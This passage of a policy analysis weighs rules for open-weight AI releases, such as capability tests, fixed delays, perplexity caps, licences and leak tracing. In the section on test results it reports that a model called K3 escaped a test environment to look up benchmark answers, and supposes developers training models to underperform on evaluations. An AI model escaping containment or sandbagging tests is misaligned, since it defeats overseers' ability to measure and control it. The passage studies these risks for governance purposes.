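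A rule that counted only pretraining could miss large differences in capability. It would treat Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as equals, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training. Yet on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

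### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A rule can also require direct tests for dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers already name these capabilities in advance and tie release decisions to the test results. The most realistic tests simulate an attack. For a biological weapon, evaluators might ask novices to carry out a safe stand-in for the main laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with help succeed.

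Whether a commitment would have blocked K3's release depends on its threshold. In the joint British and American tests, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack and never exploited Chrome to run code of its choice. A rule that blocked only models capable of that Chrome exploit would have let Moonshot publish K3. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed an attack, so a rule that blocked release after a single success would have stopped it.

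A single success is probably the better standard for an open model, because whoever downloads it can try as often as they like. If an attack works 5% of the time, someone who makes fifty independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Good tests are also getting harder to find. Developers justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below a dangerous level, and a test can't show this if the model gets nearly everything right. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few usable tests remain. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role governance plans give them.

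Test results can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Constantin reports that in August 2026 K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, which would make a model look more capable than it is. A developer that wants permission to publish might train its model to do badly on the tests so that it looks less capable.

### Distance from the frontier

A negotiator would naturally measure how far a model trails the best closed one. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's scores when its weights came out, so a rule requiring a fifteen-month gap would have delayed their release until about July 2027.

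Testers already disagree by months about how far a model lags the frontier, and they would also have to agree on which models count as the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has disclosed results for three unreleased models, including one from November that scores well above Fable 5.2, its best public model. If the rule counts only public models, Anthropic could make its open rivals wait longer by releasing its own models later. Counting private models would make open developers depend on dates and scores that only Anthropic can supply.

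A rule based on rank, such as one covering China's top ten models, is simpler but easier to manipulate. If a company released three slightly different versions of a better model, the model in eighth place would fall to eleventh. Its developer could then publish the weights, even though the model was as valuable and as dangerous as before. How far a model trails the leading ones doesn't measure its danger either, because a model that could help someone make a virus can still do so when it is fifteen months behind.

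### A fixed delay

The simplest rule would let a developer publish each model's weights a fixed time after first offering the model as a hosted service. Nobody would need a ranking or a difficult test, and users would know when to expect the weights. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. A fifteen-month delay would have moved publication to October 2027.

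That is about three months later than under the distance rule, because the delay runs from Moonshot's own launch instead of from when a closed rival first reached the same level. A developer further behind would lose more. If it launched a model already fifteen months behind, it would have to wait another fifteen months under the fixed delay, though the negotiator would gain almost nothing from the wait.

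The delay requires a precise definition of a new model. If K3.1 Pro counted as a version of K3, Moonshot could have published it three months sooner than if it counted as a new model. A developer could exploit such a rule by launching a weak version early to start the delay, then improving it until the day it may publish. The delay should therefore run separately for each final set of weights. A university with no hosted service would need another way to start the delay, perhaps by depositing a copy of the weights with the regulator.

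A month of delay also creates a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before. If growth doubled from the 2 points a month in the running example, a negotiator who needed a gap of 30 points could cut the delay from fifteen months to seven and a half. A formula that shortened the delay as progress sped up would spare users a lot of unnecessary loss, but it would again require measuring progress.

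A delay reduces danger only if people use the time. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, but developing and distributing a vaccine may take longer than the delay.

| Rule | Where K3 stood | Would it have stopped the July release? |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10^26 training operations | Probably less than half of that | Probably not |
| Can't break into Chrome | Never ran code of its choice | No |
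| Can't complete a simulated network attack | Completed one | Yes |
| At least fifteen months behind the frontier | About three months behind | Yes, until about July 2027 |
| Fifteen months after its own hosted launch | About two weeks after | Yes, until October 2027 |

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a different measure, for limits on AI development in general. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers use perplexity to set shared limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

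perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Pretraining loss, which developers usually report, is the logarithm of perplexity.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.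 OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which is the problem Ash faced when it alone stopped publishing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

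Perplexity does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability (137 against 149), so a perplexity limit would stop GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

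Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the score worse without making the model worse. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be excellent at everything else. Kaplan's third objection is that companies would shift effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Kaplan thinks this kind of training is more likely to produce behaviour that developers didn't intend.

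One advantage of perplexity is that outsiders can measure it for an open model if the developer publishes the base model. Ivanov did this for 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If those figures hold, a cap based on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

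A cap that applied only to published models would therefore widen the gap between open and closed models, but open models would keep improving. The best closed models gain about 16.6 points a year on the same index. If capped open models gained 6.9, they would fall about 10 points further behind each year. But Ivanov's estimate comes from uncapped models, and developers who could no longer improve their pretraining would probably put much more into other ways of improving their models. A limit that allowed K3 would also have allowed K3.1 Pro, which presumably has the same base model.

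### What developers have promised

Developers' existing promises about open release cover only dangerous models, so none would require a company to withhold the harmless assistant. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and several have published their own frameworks.

Meta's framework of February 2025 is the most explicit about release. If Meta judges that a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, it promises not to release the model until safeguards have lowered the risk. If the model would make such an attack possible, Meta promises to stop developing it. But *Beyond the Binary* reports that when Meta released Llama 4 two months later, it published no assessment of the model against the framework. The framework doesn't commit Meta to publishing one.

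Google DeepMind's framework is less direct. It lists dangerous capability levels and recommends how securely to guard the weights of a model that reaches them. Publishing the weights would make guarding them pointless, so the framework presumably rules out open release of such models. When *Beyond the Binary* came out in July 2025, Mistral, the leading French developer, had published only a framework for moderating what users type in.

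In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed its planned open-weight model, gpt-oss, over safety concerns. Before releasing it that August, OpenAI's staff retrained the larger version as an attacker might, to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of the "High" level in OpenAI's framework and did worse than the company's closed o3 model. This is a much better test for an open model than trying it with its safeguards on, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

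However, companies set different thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That May, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But as *Beyond the Binary* points out, nothing prevents one company from publishing a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

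### Tiers and licences

Developers can also share a model with some people without publishing it. *Beyond the Binary* proposes keeping open release for most models and restricting those that exceed a safety threshold. Approved researchers could download the restricted models through an application process like the one for medical records in the UK Biobank. Others could run the models in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

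Only the sandbox lets the host withdraw access later. Neither channel gives a ministry a free model to run its tax office, so a model in the restricted tier would add little to a state's fallback. But the tiers depend on how dangerous a model is, so a harmless model worth 80 would stay in the open tier.

Another possible middle course is to publish weights under a licence, but K3's licence hardly affects the states that an access bargain is supposed to attract. Besides the separate agreement for large hosting businesses, it requires products above certain numbers of users or amounts of revenue to display Moonshot's branding. According to TechInformed, these terms don't apply to purely internal use, so a government department could use K3 for its own paperwork without having to meet them. A stricter licence would be hard to enforce. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military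 work even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

### Removing the dangerous knowledge

Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make it safer by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's exploit test, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

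Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do. According to Moonshot's own figures, reported by Constantin, the released model scored below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. AISI later found that K3.1 Pro was about as good as a closed model from June at attacking AISI's simulated networks, so the cuts didn't produce a harmless model.

Hacking skills may be unusually hard to remove from a model, because someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program already knows much of what an attacker needs. Specialised knowledge of viruses overlaps less with ordinary work. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AISI trained models with about 7 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered material about biological threats. The models resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of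 text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a determined state could afford much more training than that.

Methods that remove knowledge or lock in safeguards after training are less mature. *Beyond the Binary* describes unlearning, which is meant to erase particular knowledge, and Tampering Attack Resistance, which is meant to make safeguards survive retraining. Researchers don't yet know whether unlearning will work on large models or withstand determined attempts to reverse it. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it for another purpose.

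Removing dangerous data would not ease the negotiator's problem, even if it worked perfectly. It is an attractive compromise for supporters of open release because the model stays useful. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

### A commitment with two clauses

A compromise could address danger and bargaining in separate clauses. Under the first, developers would not publish any model that failed independent safety tests, however old it was. Under the second, they would publish all other models once they were six months behind the frontier, on a schedule that users could plan around.

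In the running example, the best free model is now about three months behind, so it is worth 94 if the closed model is worth 100. A six-month delay would lower its value to 88, and a fifteen-month delay would lower it to 70.

| | Six months | Fifteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Best free model | 88 | 70 |
| Largest concession a state would accept | 12 | 30 |
| State's position if it signs and gives up that much | 88 | 70 |
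| Loss compared with today's free model | 6 | 24 |

The shorter delay could support only modest commitments, such as incident reporting, because it would leave a signatory at most 6 points worse off than it is now. A provider could make up that difference with some cheap computing power.

This might satisfy some people on each side. Supporters of open release would lose three months but gain a promise that companies would keep publishing. People worried about misuse would get a ban that didn't expire because a model was old. Critics who suspect a cartel would still object to any delay for harmless models, but six months gives closed developers much less protection than fifteen. The developers would still need the conditional pledge described earlier.

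The most useful exception would let every developer match the best free model but not beat it, extending the rule suggested earlier for American companies. Drafters would have to apply it skill by skill. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro is worse at exploiting software flaws than V4.1-Flash, but it is the strongest open-weight model overall. Its hacking skills would therefore not justify a delay, but the delay would still apply because of its overall strength.

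A regulator would also need the power to extend the delay when someone discovers a new danger shortly before a release. The extension should lapse unless the regulator publishes its reasons and completes the tests within, say, ninety days. Without that limit, a six-month delay could turn into a permanent ban.

### Who released the weights?

An ordinary breach would be obvious, since a developer that wants users has to tell people where to find its model. Responsibility is harder to prove when weights appear anonymously.

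Model weights have leaked before. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a watermarked copy of an old Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it.

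A provider that licenses weights to thirty governments could likewise make tiny changes to each copy, so that it could trace a leaked file to the government that received it. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people can still get around current watermarking and tracing techniques. Even when tracing works, it shows whose copy leaked, but not whether the government leaked it deliberately or a hacker stole it.

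A developer could disguise a release by having an unknown company publish the model under another name. Investigators could check for this by comparing the published weights with the developer's own, because light retraining usually changes most weights only slightly. A rule would also have to cover a file of changes that turns an old public model into a new one. Otherwise the developer could publish that file and claim never to have released the new model.

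Distillation would be a better disguise. The developer could let a friendly company query its private model without limit, and the company could then train and publish a copy with completely different weights. To outsiders, this would look like distillation without permission, which is itself difficult to prove. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

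One answer is to penalize a developer for any leak of its withheld weights, whoever caused it. In the earlier example, Birch could gain at most $125 million by publishing before Ash responded. If each developer deposited $150 million and lost it whenever its withheld weights appeared in public, Birch would gain nothing by staging a leak. An honest developer with a 2% chance of a leak each year would expect to lose $3 million a year, which would give it a good reason to improve its security. A developer could still release a disguised distillation without losing its deposit, and the deposit wouldn't deter a government willing to pay $150 million to end the agreement.
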